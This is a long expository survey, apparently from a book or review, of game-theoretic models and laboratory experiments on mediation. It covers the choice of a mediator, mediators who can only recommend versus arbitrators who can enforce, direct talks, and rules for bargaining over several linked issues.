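| Share of strong states | Chance of war under the most peaceful efficient mediator | Chance of war under the neutral mediator |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 18% |
| 40% | 0 | 48% |
| 50% | 0 | 56% |
| 55% | 0 | 0 |

When only one state in ten is strong, a strong state expects a payoff of 5.6 from going to war, so even the most peaceful mediator must allow some war to persuade it to take part. When half are strong, the neutral mediator must also let a quarter of the disputes between two strong states end in war, since otherwise weak states would claim to be strong. When more than 52 per cent are strong, a strong state would lose more by fighting strong states than it would gain by fighting weak ones, so every type prefers the mediator who always settles.

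The neutral solution therefore changes abruptly at 52 per cent, much as it does in the prize problem when the fallbacks change slightly. When half of all states are strong, the neutral mediator gives a strong state only 0.125 more than the peaceful mediator does and a weak state 2 less, so someone who cares about both types has little reason to choose the neutral mediator.

Making peace more valuable to weak states does not help. If a war between two weak states left each with 1 instead of 2, a weak state would risk a larger loss by claiming to be strong. The mediator could then deter false claims with less war between strong states, which makes war between unlike states attractive to strong states in more cases. The neutral mediator would then cause war whenever fewer than 57 per cent of states were strong. Kim points out that this perverse effect occurs in the model generally.

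### A public vote

Kim also looks for the mediator the states would not vote to replace, adapting Peter Cramton and Thomas Palfrey's 1995 theory of ratification. An outsider who knows neither state's type proposes a new mediator, so the proposal reveals nothing. Both states vote openly, and the new mediator replaces the current one only if both approve. If one refuses, the current mediator stays, but each state draws conclusions from the other's vote and can still go to war. Kim argues that public voting suits international disputes, where a state may want its displeasure known.

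The conclusions that states draw from a refusal have to be credible. If a state refuses, its opponent works out which types would gain from refusing if everyone concluded that those types had refused, and updates its beliefs accordingly. Kim calls a mediator threat-secure if no alternative could win unanimous approval under these conditions.

Suppose that 40 per cent of states are strong, the current mediator always settles, and the outsider proposes the neutral mediator. Strong states approve, because they would get 5.6 instead of 5. A state that refuses therefore looks weak, so a strong opponent will go to war with it and a weak opponent will settle. A weak state that refuses thus expects 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.4. It would also get 3.4 under the neutral mediator, so it gains nothing by refusing. If the proposed mediator caused war between unlike states only half the time, a weak state would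 expect 4.2 and would strictly prefer to approve.

Now suppose the current mediator is the neutral one and the outsider proposes a mediator who always settles. The proposal fails because strong states refuse it. A state that approves therefore looks weak, and a strong state that refuses can go to war with that opponent and get 6 instead of 5.

Kim proves that the same reasoning holds for every pair of efficient mediators in the model. The states can always move to a mediator who causes more war, but never to one who causes less, so only the neutral mediator is threat-secure. Every efficient mediator would also win a vote against having no mediator.

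Holmstrom and Myerson's durability test gives a different answer because it assumes that a failed vote does not change what the parties believe or how they use the current rule. Under this assumption, a weak state could refuse the neutral mediator and still get its settlement of 5. Kim finds that every interim incentive efficient mediator in this model is durable. The prediction that informed parties choose the least peaceful mediator therefore depends on refusals being public and on what the parties infer from them.

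It also depends on honest reporting. In the example, the neutral mediator settles whenever the two reports match. If every state claimed to be strong, there would never be a war, and no state would want to be the only one to report weakness, since that would make war certain. The states could therefore hire the least peaceful mediator and still get the peaceful outcome.

### Where the prediction fails

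Kim's result requires a strong state that would rather fight a known weak opponent than settle, and the prize problem has no such party. A strong party gets 0.40 if the talks fail and 0.50 from a coin toss, so it accepts the coin toss even if it is sure that its opponent is weak. A weak party can therefore publicly refuse the neutral rule and still get 0.50, instead of the 0.4125 that the neutral rule would give it. If the parties start with the coin toss, they keep it in a public vote, although Myerson's axioms select the neutral rule. If they start with the neutral rule, they keep that too, because strong parties refuse to give it up.

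Being exposed as weak hurts a party only if the opponent can use the information. A mediator removes this danger by ignoring all reports and choosing an outcome that every type prefers to disagreement. The danger remains if the settlement is fixed but some types would reject it.

Kim concedes that, in general, neither the set of neutral solutions nor the set of threat-secure mediators need contain the other. The proof that the two sets coincide assumes that types are independent, that strong types are equally common on both sides, and that the states cannot pay each other to avoid war. Kim reports that adding a third outcome, an unproductive stalemate, does not change the results much.

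The more general game in Kim's 2020 paper does not remove the difficulty either, because it singles out the neutral solution only if equilibria must also be coherent. Kim lists that paper as dormant in *Working Papers and Research-in-Progress*.

The prediction also changes if the parties know little about their own types when they choose. Suppose that in the war example only some states know their types when they pick the mediator, and the rest learn them before the mediation begins. A state that does not know its type prefers the peaceful mediator, who always settles, so asking for that mediator is a weaker sign that a state is weak. If half of all states know their types, the uninformed half and the informed weak states ask for the peaceful mediator, and three quarters of this group are weak. A strong state that goes to war with one of them expects 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5, the same as it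 gets from the settlement. If fewer than half know their types, a weak state can ask for the peaceful mediator without provoking a war.

In a 2020 note, *Efficient and Neutral Mechanisms in Almost Ex Ante Bargaining Problems*, Kim considered parties who choose at nearly this early stage, and later used part of the note in an article on social contracts. As a practical remedy, the example suggests that firms name a mediator in their original contract, or states in a treaty, before a dispute makes either side strong or weak. Even if one side already has some idea of how a future dispute would go, its support for a peaceful mediator will reveal little.

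In some related problems, private information does not distort the choice. Skreta and Koessler study an informed party who decides what information others will receive. The party's best plan before it learns its information may not be best afterwards, but it remains best if the others each choose between two actions and each has more reason to take an action when the rest take it too.

### What people choose in the laboratory

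Kim and Lim ran what they describe as the first systematic laboratory study of how an informed party chooses a mediator. This party, the principal, knows its own type and chooses among mediators, including one who makes peace as likely as possible and one whom the stronger type prefers. Myerson's theory for an informed principal, which Kim and Lim call the theory of the neutral optimum, predicts that the principal will choose the second. According to the theory, only that mediator is a compromise between the two types that the principal can credibly justify in their setting.

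Subjects chose the neutral mediator no more often than the peaceful one. Kim and Lim report that principals of both types saw that they needed to choose without revealing their type and looked for a compromise between the types, but consistently found the peaceful mediator more convincing. Kim and Lim conclude that the strategic reasoning behind the neutral optimum "fails to materialize in the lab".

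Subjects seem to have understood the problem of information leakage but resolved it differently than the theory predicts. This is more damaging to the theory than if they had ignored leakage, because in that case a defender could expect them to learn with experience. The results fit the theory's prediction that both types will make the same compromise better than its prediction that the compromise will favour the strong type.

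The subjects were not necessarily making a mistake. As in the public vote, the choice of mediator is informative only if the types choose differently. In the war example, the strong type's advantage depends on weak opponents admitting that they are weak. Suppose that one state picks the mediator and the other sees the choice. If only strong states pick the neutral mediator, a weak opponent knows that it faces a strong state. It will then also claim to be strong, because this mediator settles disputes between two strong states and the claim gets it 5 instead of 1. The strong state also gets 5, no more than it would have got from the peaceful mediator.

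With these payoffs, a weak opponent reports honestly only if the chance that it faces a strong state is at most three in seven. If all strong states pick the neutral mediator, the chance is that low only if at least 89 per cent of weak states pick it too. So a strong subject who expects a fifth of weak subjects to pick the peaceful mediator has nothing to gain from the neutral one.

Picking the peaceful mediator can also be safe for weak states. If at least half of the strong states pick it, no more than three quarters of the states that pick it are weak, and a strong opponent has no reason to go to war. So everyone picking the peaceful mediator is as self-sustaining as everyone picking the neutral one, and it gives the average state more. A state that expects others to pick the peaceful mediator can reasonably pick it too.

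The experiment is therefore evidence against the neutral mediator as a prediction of what people will do, and particularly against the extra conditions that theorists use to rule out other equilibria. It matters less for Myerson's axioms as a standard of fairness, since subjects may reject a fair compromise or accept an unfair one. It also does not show what two informed parties with equal power would do, because one party picks the mediator alone in Kim and Lim's experiment. In Kim's vote, both parties must approve the mediator, and a party that refuses reveals some of its private information.

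## When the mediator can only recommend

In the solutions described so far, the mediator's choice is binding once the parties have agreed to take part. Suppose instead that the mediator only recommends an outcome, and either party can refuse it and take its disagreement payoff. In the prize problem, even the coin toss then fails. Both parties want the toss, because each expects 0.50 from it. But once the coin has landed, the loser gets 0 if it accepts the result and 0.15 or 0.40 if it refuses, so it refuses. The same happens after every draw, whatever the odds, so every mediation ends in disagreement.

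### Making the draw binding

The mediator does not need the power to enforce agreements if the parties can bind themselves before the draw. For example, they could hand the prize to an agent who delivers it to the winner as soon as the coin lands, so the loser cannot refuse the outcome. If the prize is divisible, they do not need a draw. When half of it is worth 0.50 to each party, an even split gives each of them for certain what the coin toss gives on average, and neither regrets it afterwards.

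In both cases, each party can judge a recommendation before it takes effect. The truthful rules for the prize all give each honest party at least its fallback. Even under the neutral solution (a = 1), which favours strong types most, a weak party gets 0.325 against a strong one, more than its fallback of 0.15. The right to refuse creates one new way to cheat. A strong party could claim to be weak, accept 0.50 from a weak opponent, and refuse 0.325 from a strong one to take its fallback of 0.40. It would expect 0.45 from this plan, but 0.5375 from honesty.

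So in the prize problem, a mediator who cannot enforce agreements can use the same rules as an arbitrator, as long as the draw is binding, though making disagreement final is a harder problem.

### Deals after a breakdown

As noted earlier, two honest strong parties whose talks break down would both gain by tossing a coin. A mediator without enforcement power cannot stop them, and weak parties who expect the toss have no reason to be honest.

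Under the neutral solution, two strong parties never agree, and a weak party expects 0.4125 if it is honest. If it claims to be strong, it gets 0.675 against a weak opponent and now gets 0.50, rather than 0.15, against a strong one, so it expects 0.5875. Every party then claims to be strong, every mediation breaks down, and every pair tosses a coin afterwards, so the outcome is the same as if the mediator had tossed a coin at the start. The generalised Nash solution fails in the same way, because a weak party would expect 0.558 from claiming to be strong and 0.442 from being honest.

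Renegotiation is less harmful if it only sometimes succeeds. Suppose that a third of the pairs whose talks break down later toss a coin, and the rest take their fallbacks. If the mediator ends the talks whenever both parties report strength, only two thirds of those cases end in final disagreement. This is as if a were 0.67, so the mediator can give a strong party at most 0.617 against a weak one. A strong party gets the same amount in the generalised Nash solution, which the mediator can still implement by breaking off the talks more often than the solution itself requires. The mediator cannot implement the neutral solution, because it needs every breakdown to be final.

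Van Damme and Lang conclude that efficiency is "indispensable" to a bargaining theory when the parties can renegotiate, because rational parties would not accept a rule if they knew that they might later abandon its outcome. They therefore consider neither Harsanyi and Selten's solution nor Myerson's viable where the parties have limited means of commitment. Since they also reject the utilitarian rule, they conclude that the field does not yet have a good solution for such problems. By their theorem on efficient rules, the coin toss is the only option for an even-handed mediator in the prize problem.

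Their objection applies only when a breakdown wastes something. In the variant where a strong party's fallback is 0.60, two strong parties get 1.20 in total without an agreement, so they have no better deal to return to.

### Committing to withdraw

Other authors think mediators can make a threat of breakdown credible. Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, point out that professional mediators have long-term reputations to protect, since a mediator who gives in once will find it harder to get honest reports in the next case. They also cite a 1994 article for legal practitioners by Jennifer Brown and Ian Ayres, which discusses concrete ways for a mediator to commit to such a threat. Hörner and colleagues argue that in international disputes, both mediators and disputants often see the value of a mediator who is prepared to quit, especially when the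 disputants claim to be strong.

A reputation gives the mediator a reason to stay away, but the parties can still settle on their own. A clause forbidding this would not help much, since both would gladly waive it after a breakdown. The threat therefore works best when the failure of the talks leads to something the parties cannot undo. A war destroys part of what the states are fighting over, and a firm that has signed with its other partner can no longer accept a deal. If the parties can resume talks right away, van Damme and Lang's objection is hard to answer.

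### Hiding a weak opponent

A mediator without enforcement faces another difficulty when one party would rather fight a weak opponent than accept the terms an arbitrator would impose. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) study this case in the model from an earlier section, where some breakdown can be unavoidable. In the same example, half of all states are strong and war leaves 0.8 of the pie, 80 per cent of which goes to a strong state fighting a weak one.

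A strong state gets 0.64 from fighting a weak one and 0.40 from fighting another strong one, an average of 0.52. The arbitrator who minimises the probability of war gives a strong state 0.597 against a weak one. A mediator cannot recommend this split, because an unequal split would reveal to the strong state that its opponent is weak, and the strong state would then fight to get 0.64. If the mediator instead always recommended 0.64 for a strong state facing a weak one, weak states would have more reason to claim to be strong, and the mediator would have to deter them with a higher probability of war.

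The mediator can solve this by sometimes recommending an equal split to a strong state and a weak one. In the example, it does so 31 per cent of the time and otherwise recommends 0.64 for the strong state. It recommends an equal split to two weak states. It recommends an equal split to two strong states 43 per cent of the time, and otherwise it withdraws and war follows.

Consider a strong state that hears a recommendation of 0.50. If it knew that its opponent was weak, it would fight, and if it knew that its opponent was strong, it would accept. It can work out from the rule that the opponent is weak with probability 5/12. War would therefore give it

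5/12 × 0.64 + 7/12 × 0.40 = 0.50,

exactly what the mediator recommends, so it is willing to accept. Over the two possible recommendations, a strong state gets 0.69 × 0.64 + 0.31 × 0.50 = 0.597 on average against a weak one, the same as the arbitrator would give it. Every type has the same expected payoff as under arbitration, and the risk of war is the same. Hörner and colleagues prove that this holds throughout their model: a mediator who can only recommend is as good at preventing war as an arbitrator who can enforce.

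In face-to-face talks, the states cannot hide anything this way. Hörner and colleagues model such talks as a conference where both states announce their types at the same time. A public lottery, with odds that depend on the announcements, then decides whether the conference produces a proposal or ends in war. The last column of this table comes from putting the example's numbers into their formulas for the best honest equilibrium.

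| | Arbitrator | Mediator | Direct talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong state's share against a weak one | 0.597 | 0.64 or 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Chance of war between two strong states | 57% | 57% | 82% |
| Share of disputes that end in war | 14% | 14% | 21% |
| Strong state expects | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.529 |
| Weak state expects | 0.451 | 0.451 | 0.430 |

Only weak states benefit from mediation. Strong states do slightly better in direct talks, because the mediator gives them no more than they would expect from war. A state that asks for mediation could therefore look weak, the problem Kim studied in the choice between mediators.

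Whether mediation beats direct talks depends on the cost of war and on how common strong states are. With the payoffs in the example, mediation does better than direct talks when between 41 and 58 per cent of states are strong. If fewer are strong, the best mediator never recommends an equal split to unlike states, so it has no information to conceal and direct talks do as well. If more are strong, every state accepts an equal split and doesn't need a mediator.

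When war is more destructive, mediation always does better than direct talks, unless an equal split already prevents war. Suppose that war leaves 0.7 of the pie. A strong state then gets 0.56 from fighting a weak one and 0.35 from fighting a strong one. It could pretend to be weak, then accept 0.44 from a strong opponent and fight a weak one. To discourage this, the mediator sometimes recommends a split of 0.56 and 0.44 even to two weak states, so a state that hears a recommendation of 0.44 cannot be sure that its opponent is strong. In direct talks, the only remedy is to offer strong states more than 0.56 for admitting their strength, which gives weak states more reason to pretend to be strong.

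### What the equivalence depends on

The mediator can match the arbitrator because a strong state's payoff from war depends on its opponent's type. A strong state that does not know its opponent's type will accept 0.50, although it would refuse if it knew that its opponent was weak. If war gave a strong state 0.52 against either type, it would refuse 0.50 no matter what the mediator hid.

The result also requires the mediator to keep both reports confidential and to withdraw when the rule requires it. Without the commitment to withdraw, an arbitrator does even worse than a mediator. An arbitrator who always imposed peace would have to give strong and weak states the same expected share, since otherwise every state would report whichever type got more. In the symmetric example, that share is 0.50, so a strong state, which expects 0.52 from war, would stay away. Hörner and colleagues find that,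 in their model, no arbitration rule without this commitment can attract the parties, whereas a mediator without it can still be of some use, though no more than direct talks.

Hörner and colleagues assume that war always follows when the mediator withdraws, although two strong states would each prefer an equal split to the 0.40 they get from fighting. Their theorem covers only the rule that minimises the risk of war, when the states are symmetric and each has two possible types, so it does not show that a mediator who can only recommend can match an arbitrator with a different aim. The mediator in the model is neutral and has no money or information of its own. Hörner and colleagues concede that a country such as the United States does not fit this description when it mediates, but note that single states make up less than a third of the mediators in international conflicts.

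### When a go-between adds nothing

*When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay 2010) proves that two countries can reach any outcome by talking directly that they could reach through a mediator with no information of its own. In the model, everyone knows each country's chance of winning a war, but only the country itself knows its cost of fighting. The result holds whether the mediator is neutral or biased, whether it wants peace or war, and however many private or public meetings it holds.

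Their introductory example shows why a mediator might not help. Country 1 demands a share of a territory, and country 2 accepts or goes to war. Suppose that country 1 has a 40 per cent chance of winning and a cost of 0.1, while country 2's cost is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. Country 2 accepts a demand of up to 0.5 if its cost is low and up to 0.9 if its cost is high. Country 2 would always accept a demand of 0.5, but country 1 demands 0.9 because that gives it 0.6 on average, even though it leads to war half the time.

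If a mediator asked country 2 about its cost and passed the answer on to country 1, country 2 would always claim a low cost to get the smaller demand. If the mediator kept the answer secret, country 1 would know no more than before and would still demand 0.9. The risk of war would be 50 per cent either way.

In the general proof, the countries replace the mediator with a lottery that neither controls. Each announces its type and, at the same moment, a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole-number part, so that 0.70 and 0.45 give 0.15. As long as one country picks its number at random, the result is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the other does. The countries can therefore use it to choose each outcome with the same probability as the mediator would have.

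In the prize problem, as in Fey and Ramsay's model, a party's fallback depends only on its own type. Two parties could therefore run the neutral rule with sealed envelopes. Each writes down its type and a random number, and they open the envelopes together and combine the two numbers. If party 1 is strong and party 2 is weak, party 1 gets the prize when the result is below 0.675. If both report being strong, the talks end. Learning the other's type does not give either party a reason to refuse, because its own fallback stays the same. All a mediator does in this problem is make the reports simultaneous, and envelopes do that too.

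In Hörner and colleagues' model, by contrast, a strong state would learn from the envelopes that it faces a weak one, and it would refuse any share below 0.64. The two results are therefore consistent. Whether a mediator can help depends on whether learning the other side's secret would change what a party will accept. Learning the other side's military strength usually would, but learning its resolve or costs would not. In a real dispute, each side may have secrets of both kinds.

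Fey and Ramsay's proof also relies on a threat. If either country departs from the agreed plan, both reject the resulting settlement, each only because it expects the other to. Two countries that both prefer the settlement to war might not carry out the threat, just as two strong parties might not accept a breakdown over the prize.

The theorem implies that mediators should help mainly when they know something that the disputants do not. Fey and Ramsay give the example of the American official Robert Gates, who met Pakistani and Indian leaders during a crisis in 1990 and shared conclusions from US intelligence and war games. They also reanalyse data on 688 interstate disputes, in which William Dixon had earlier found that mediation promotes peaceful settlement. When they separate mediators who only carry information from those who do more, they find that the first group has no significant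 effect on whether a dispute ends. This is only weak evidence for the theorem, because disputes that attract only a go-between may differ in other ways from those that attract a more powerful mediator.

A mediator might also help the parties learn how much they value a settlement. In *Shuttle Diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) model a mediator who moves back and forth between the parties, helps each do so gradually and in private, and proposes terms. They show that this procedure always allows an efficient settlement, which no one-shot procedure can guarantee in their setting. Fey and Ramsay's theorem does not cover this case, because the countries in their model know their own costs from the start.

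### Testing the mediator in the laboratory

Casella and colleagues tested Hörner and colleagues' mediator on 144 subjects, most of them students at Columbia University and Barnard College. Pairs of subjects bargained over 100 points. If they failed to agree, only 70 points remained. A strong subject matched with a weak one got all 70, and two subjects of the same type got 35 each. In half of the sessions, each subject had a 1 in 2 chance of being strong in each round, and in the other half a 1 in 3 chance.

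Each group of subjects bargained under three procedures. In one, the two bargainers sent each other messages about their strength and then made demands. In another, they sent confidential messages to a computer, which applied the optimal rule. In the third, another subject acted as mediator. The computer's rule stayed on a screen in the room throughout. When half the subjects were strong, for instance, the computer recommended 70 points for a strong subject against a weak one with probability 5/8 and otherwise an equal split. If both claimed to be strong, it withdrew half the time.

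| | Direct talks | Human mediator | Computer mediator | Theory for the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Half are strong* | | | | |
| Weak subjects who admit weakness | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| Pairs that reach agreement | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| *One third are strong* | | | | |
| Weak subjects who admit weakness | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| Pairs that reach agreement | 49% | 40% | 46% | 78% |

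Weak subjects were about twice as likely to admit their weakness to the computer as to their opponent. But pairs with the computer mediator reached agreement no more often than pairs who talked directly, and far less often than the theory predicts.

Casella and colleagues trace part of the shortfall to the same device that makes mediation superior in theory. When half of the subjects are strong, the computer sometimes recommends an equal split to hide a weak opponent, and the recommendation leaves a strong subject exactly indifferent. If everyone reports honestly, a strong subject who hears it faces a weak opponent with probability 3/7, and conflict is worth

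3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50 points.

Any lying upsets this balance. If one weak subject in ten claims to be strong, the probability of a weak opponent rises to about 0.437 and conflict is worth slightly more than 50, so a strong subject should reject the equal split. Once strong subjects expect one another to reject it, accepting gains them nothing against a strong opponent and loses them 20 points against a weak one. All strong subjects therefore reject equal splits in equilibrium, however small the initial amount of lying. They may also reject them when everyone is honest, which lowers the share of pairs that agree from 87.5 to about 56 per cent.

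The subjects did not go that far. Strong subjects who had reported honestly rejected just over a third of the equal splits. The other main source of conflict was weak subjects who still claimed to be strong, because the computer withdrew more often after two claims of strength than it would have after honest reports.

Hiding the opponent's strength cannot fully explain the shortfall in agreement, which also occurred when only a third of the subjects were strong. In that case the optimal rule hides nothing and never recommends an equal split to an honest strong subject. But the rule still has many equilibria with less honesty and less peace. Some strong subjects pretended to be weak and then refused the equal split that the computer recommended. They lost nothing, since they would get 70 points from a weak opponent whether they fought or settled.

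In both versions, subjects often made mistakes that barely reduced their earnings. More than 90 per cent of strong subjects and almost two thirds of weak ones earned within 5 per cent of what the best reply to the other subjects' behaviour would have given them. The optimal rule leaves the parties barely willing to report honestly and to accept, because in theory any stronger incentive would make peace less likely. Small departures from the plan can therefore cause a lot of conflict while reducing subjects' earnings only slightly.

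Casella and colleagues suggest accepting a lower theoretical rate of agreement in exchange for a rule that gives parties a stricter incentive to comply. When half of the subjects are strong, the best rule that hides nothing would in theory produce agreement 80 per cent of the time, compared with 87.5 per cent, and a little lying would not make strong subjects reject an equal split. They did not test this rule, but their results from sessions with fewer strong subjects, where the rule also hid nothing, suggest that it would still produce agreement much less often than predicted.

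The human mediators had difficulty committing to withdraw. They earned 60 points if both subjects accepted their recommendation, 40 if they withdrew and 20 if either subject rejected it, so they had some reason to withdraw when they expected a rejection. When half of the subjects were strong and both subjects in a pair claimed to be, the human mediators withdrew only 36 per cent of the time, compared with the computer's 50 per cent. When only a third were strong, the computer always withdrew after two such claims, and the human mediators were even further from the optimal rule. But they played with strangers in each round, so they could not build the reputation that would support a professional mediator's commitment.

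Mediation did better in an earlier experiment by Andreas Blume, Ernest Lai and Wooyoung Lim, published in 2023 as *Mediated Talk*. According to Casella and colleagues, it made subjects more truthful and moderately raised their payoffs. Only one side had private information in that experiment, and the mediator's rule was deliberately not the optimal one.

In *When Does Mediation Work?*, presented in 2026, Brunetti, Ferreira and Tarroux tested a mediator with a different role, suggesting what would be fair. Subjects first did a task where it was unclear whether success reflected effort or luck, and their relative performance determined what each would get without a deal. Some pairs then bargained alone. Others received a mediator's recommendation, learned what the mediator considered fair, or received a recommendation that combined the views of several mediators.

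None of these interventions consistently produced more agreements, quicker agreements or fairer ones. In preliminary results, subjects who trusted the mediator did better on all three measures than pairs without a mediator, especially when the recommendation came from several mediators. Brunetti and colleagues conclude that mediation works only when the parties trust the mediator. But the experiment varied the kind of mediation, not the subjects' trust, so the trusting subjects may have been people who reach agreement more easily.

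## Bargaining over several issues at once

In the prize problem, a party could back up a claim of strength only by accepting a higher risk of breakdown. When the parties have two issues to settle, the mediator can instead ask a party to show how much it cares about one issue by giving way on the other, without using money or risking breakdown.

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions (Extended Version)*, start with two people who must choose between options a and b. Each person's gain from choosing b instead of a is -2, -1, 1 or 2, with equal probability, and only that person knows it. When the two disagree, the one with more at stake should ideally win, but then both would claim a stake of 2. The best truthful rule that treats both people alike and both options alike is a vote, with a coin toss to break ties.

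Now suppose they face two such decisions. One person gains 2 from b on the first decision and 1 on the second, while the other loses 1 on the first and 2 on the second. Two separate votes produce two ties, and the coin tosses may give each person the decision they care about less. The mediator can instead ask each person to mark one decision as more important. If they disagree on a decision and only one of them marked it, that person wins. If they disagree and both or neither marked it, the mediator tosses a coin. People with unequal stakes do best to mark the decision where their stake is larger. When two people disagree and one has a stake of 2 and the other a stake of 1, the person with the smaller stake now wins a quarter of the time instead of half.

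Bargaining over two issues thus reduces the loss from private information but does not eliminate it. *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1992) finds that the best truthful rules for such bargains generally produce some outcomes that both parties would want to change. Renegotiation is therefore a problem here too.

### Rules that use only rankings

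In *Efficient and Incentive Compatible Mediation*, Kesten and Özyurt (2018) look for mediation rules that are efficient, that neither party would ever veto, and that make honest reporting each party's best choice whatever the other reports. Their mediator asks the parties only how they rank the outcomes, and picks a single outcome rather than a lottery.

With a single issue, no such rule exists. Suppose two partners must decide which of them will run their firm. Each privately knows whether they would rather work under the other than dissolve the firm. If only one would, the other must get the job. If both would, the mediator has to pick one, and the partner who loses would have got the job by claiming to prefer dissolving the firm.

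Suppose the partners must also decide where to put the office, and that they could share the job of running the firm. Kesten and Özyurt's approach requires four conditions:

- The partners rank the alternatives on each issue in opposite orders, and both know this.
- Each privately knows which alternatives on the main issue, here who runs the firm, it prefers to its outside option. On the second issue, everyone knows that both partners prefer any alternative to no agreement.
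- An unacceptable alternative on the main issue is a deal breaker, whatever the partner gets on the second.
- Among acceptable alternatives, each partner is willing to give up a step on the main issue for a step on the second. Kesten and Özyurt call this logrolling.

The second issue can satisfy the logrolling condition even if it matters much less overall than the main issue. In one of Kesten and Özyurt's examples, the alternatives on the main issue are worth 100, 98 and 90 to a party, and those on the second issue are worth 20, 12 and 10. Pairing the best alternative on one issue with the worst on the other, or pairing the two middle alternatives, gives a total of 110.

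The partners can trade the two issues off in three packages:

| Package | Who runs the firm | Office | Party 1's ranking | Party 2's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Party 1 | Party 2's city | 3 | 1 |
| B | Both jointly | Halfway | 2 | 2 |
| C | Party 2 | Party 1's city | 1 | 3 |

The rankings hold as long as the partner finds all three ways of running the firm acceptable. The mediator asks each partner which ones it accepts and then picks B if both accept joint management. If not, it picks whichever other package both accept:

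| | Party 2 accepts anything | Party 2 accepts joint management or running the firm itself | Party 2 insists on running the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 insists on running the firm | A | no deal | no deal |
| Party 1 accepts joint management or running the firm itself | B | B | no deal |
| Party 1 accepts anything | B | B | C |

Suppose both parties would accept anything. If party 1 insisted on running the firm, it would get the job but the office would go to party 2's city, and party 1 likes that outcome less than B. If a party overstates its flexibility, the outcome either stays the same or becomes one that party finds unacceptable. Talks fail only when no way of running the firm is acceptable to both.

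Kesten and Özyurt prove that under every rule with the three properties, the mediator puts the packages in a fixed order and picks the first one that both parties accept. Putting C first would favour party 1, and putting A first would favour party 2. Putting the middle package, B, first gives the rule they call constrained shortlisting, which treats the parties most evenly. They measure evenness by summing the squares of both parties' ranks on both issues, which gives 16 for B and 20 for A or C.

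Kesten and Özyurt (2024), in *Strategy-proof Multi-Issue Mediation*, prove that such a rule exists if and only if a condition weaker than logrolling, called quid pro quo, holds. Roughly, when the mediator compares two packages, at least one party must be willing to give way on the main issue in return for a gain on the other issue. The model also covers disputes with more than two issues if the mediator can sort the issues into those with private deal breakers and those without. But if both issues have private deal breakers, no rule has all three properties.

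A mediator who doesn't ask how strong the parties' preferences are can also miss a package that both would prefer. Suppose that each step on who runs the firm is worth 1 to either partner, while each step on the office is worth 3 to party 1 and 1.2 to party 2. If the mediator puts A first and both partners accept anything, party 1 runs the firm and the office goes to party 2's city. Both would do better if party 2 ran the firm and the office were halfway, since party 1 would lose 2 on the firm and gain 3 on the office, while party 2 would gain 2 and lose 1.2. Kesten and Özyurt still count the rule as efficient, because this change fails to help both parties under some payoffs that fit their conditions. Putting B first avoids the problem here, but with five alternatives on each issue the middle package could have the same defect.

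### A quota on claims

If the parties face many similar decisions, the mediator can learn how strong their preferences are by limiting how often each party can make each claim. This is the main idea of Jackson and Sonnenschein's *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005). Their method doesn't require money or a way to compare the parties' payoffs.

In an example with 100 copies of the restaurant problem, each party's value for the compromise is 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9 with equal probability, independently for each party and each dispute. The target is the first-best rule, under which a coin toss, worth 0.5 to each party, settles a dispute whenever the two values add up to less than 1. In a single dispute, the parties would exaggerate their values, as before.

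With a quota, each party must report each of the four values in exactly 25 disputes. A party that reports 0.9 where its value is 0.7 must therefore under-report its value in another dispute. Suppose it swaps its reports in two disputes where its values are 0.7 and 0.9. A report of 0.9 always leads to the compromise, and a report of 0.7 leads to it three quarters of the time. The party gets a total of 1.50 from the two disputes if it swaps its reports, compared with 1.55 if it reports honestly.

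The same reasoning applies to any target rule that is ex ante efficient among all rules. When a party swaps its reports between disputes, the other party still faces the same mix of reports and expects the same payoff. If the swap made the first party better off, the mediator could build it into the rule and help that party without hurting the other, so the original rule would not have been efficient.

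Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that as the number of disputes grows, some equilibrium comes arbitrarily close to the target decision in every dispute. Average payoffs approach the target in every equilibrium, so dishonest equilibria, which can lead to bad outcomes under other truthful rules, have little effect on average payoffs here. A party that is as honest as its quota allows also gets close to its target payoff whatever the other party does.

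Linking also makes the parties more willing to take part. In a single dispute, a party with a value of 0.2 expects only 0.425 from the target rule and would prefer a coin toss. Over the series, each party expects about 0.61 per dispute, compared with 0.50 from coin tosses.

The same method works in the prize example if there are many separate prizes and the parties' fallbacks vary independently from one prize to the next. Suppose the mediator lets each party claim strength for exactly half of the prizes and applies Nash's split. A claim raises a party's chance of winning by the same 0.125 for every prize, so the party has no reason to claim strength for the wrong ones. If there is even a tiny risk of breakdown when both parties claim strength for the same prize, each strictly prefers to make its claims where it really is strong, because breakdown hurts it less there. A strong party can thus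 get close to 0.625 against a weak one with almost no breakdown, whereas in a single mediation it could get this share only if nearly 18 per cent of talks failed. On average, though, neither party gets more than the 0.50 per prize that coin tosses would give it.

### Where linking fails

A party's true values rarely match its quota exactly. With 100 disputes and four equally likely values, each party has to misreport about 7 disputes on average, even if it lies as little as possible. Jackson and Sonnenschein show that the share of disputes a party must misreport falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of disputes, so with 10,000 disputes it would be about 0.7 per cent. For a buyer and a seller who trade many items, *A note on linked bargaining* describes a refined rule whose losses shrink exponentially with the number of items.

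Parties may also lie more often than the quota forces them to. Suppose there are four disputes, each party must report each of the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 once, and one party's true values are 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. One lie would fill the quota if the party reported one of the 0.9s as 0.4. But it does better to report that 0.9 as 0.7 and the 0.7 as 0.4, because it then gets the compromise more often where it values it more. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) uses a similar example with three types to correct the original proof. It shows that with K types, the number of lies can be up to K − 1 times the minimum. The share of lies still falls to zero as the number of disputes grows, so the main result stands.

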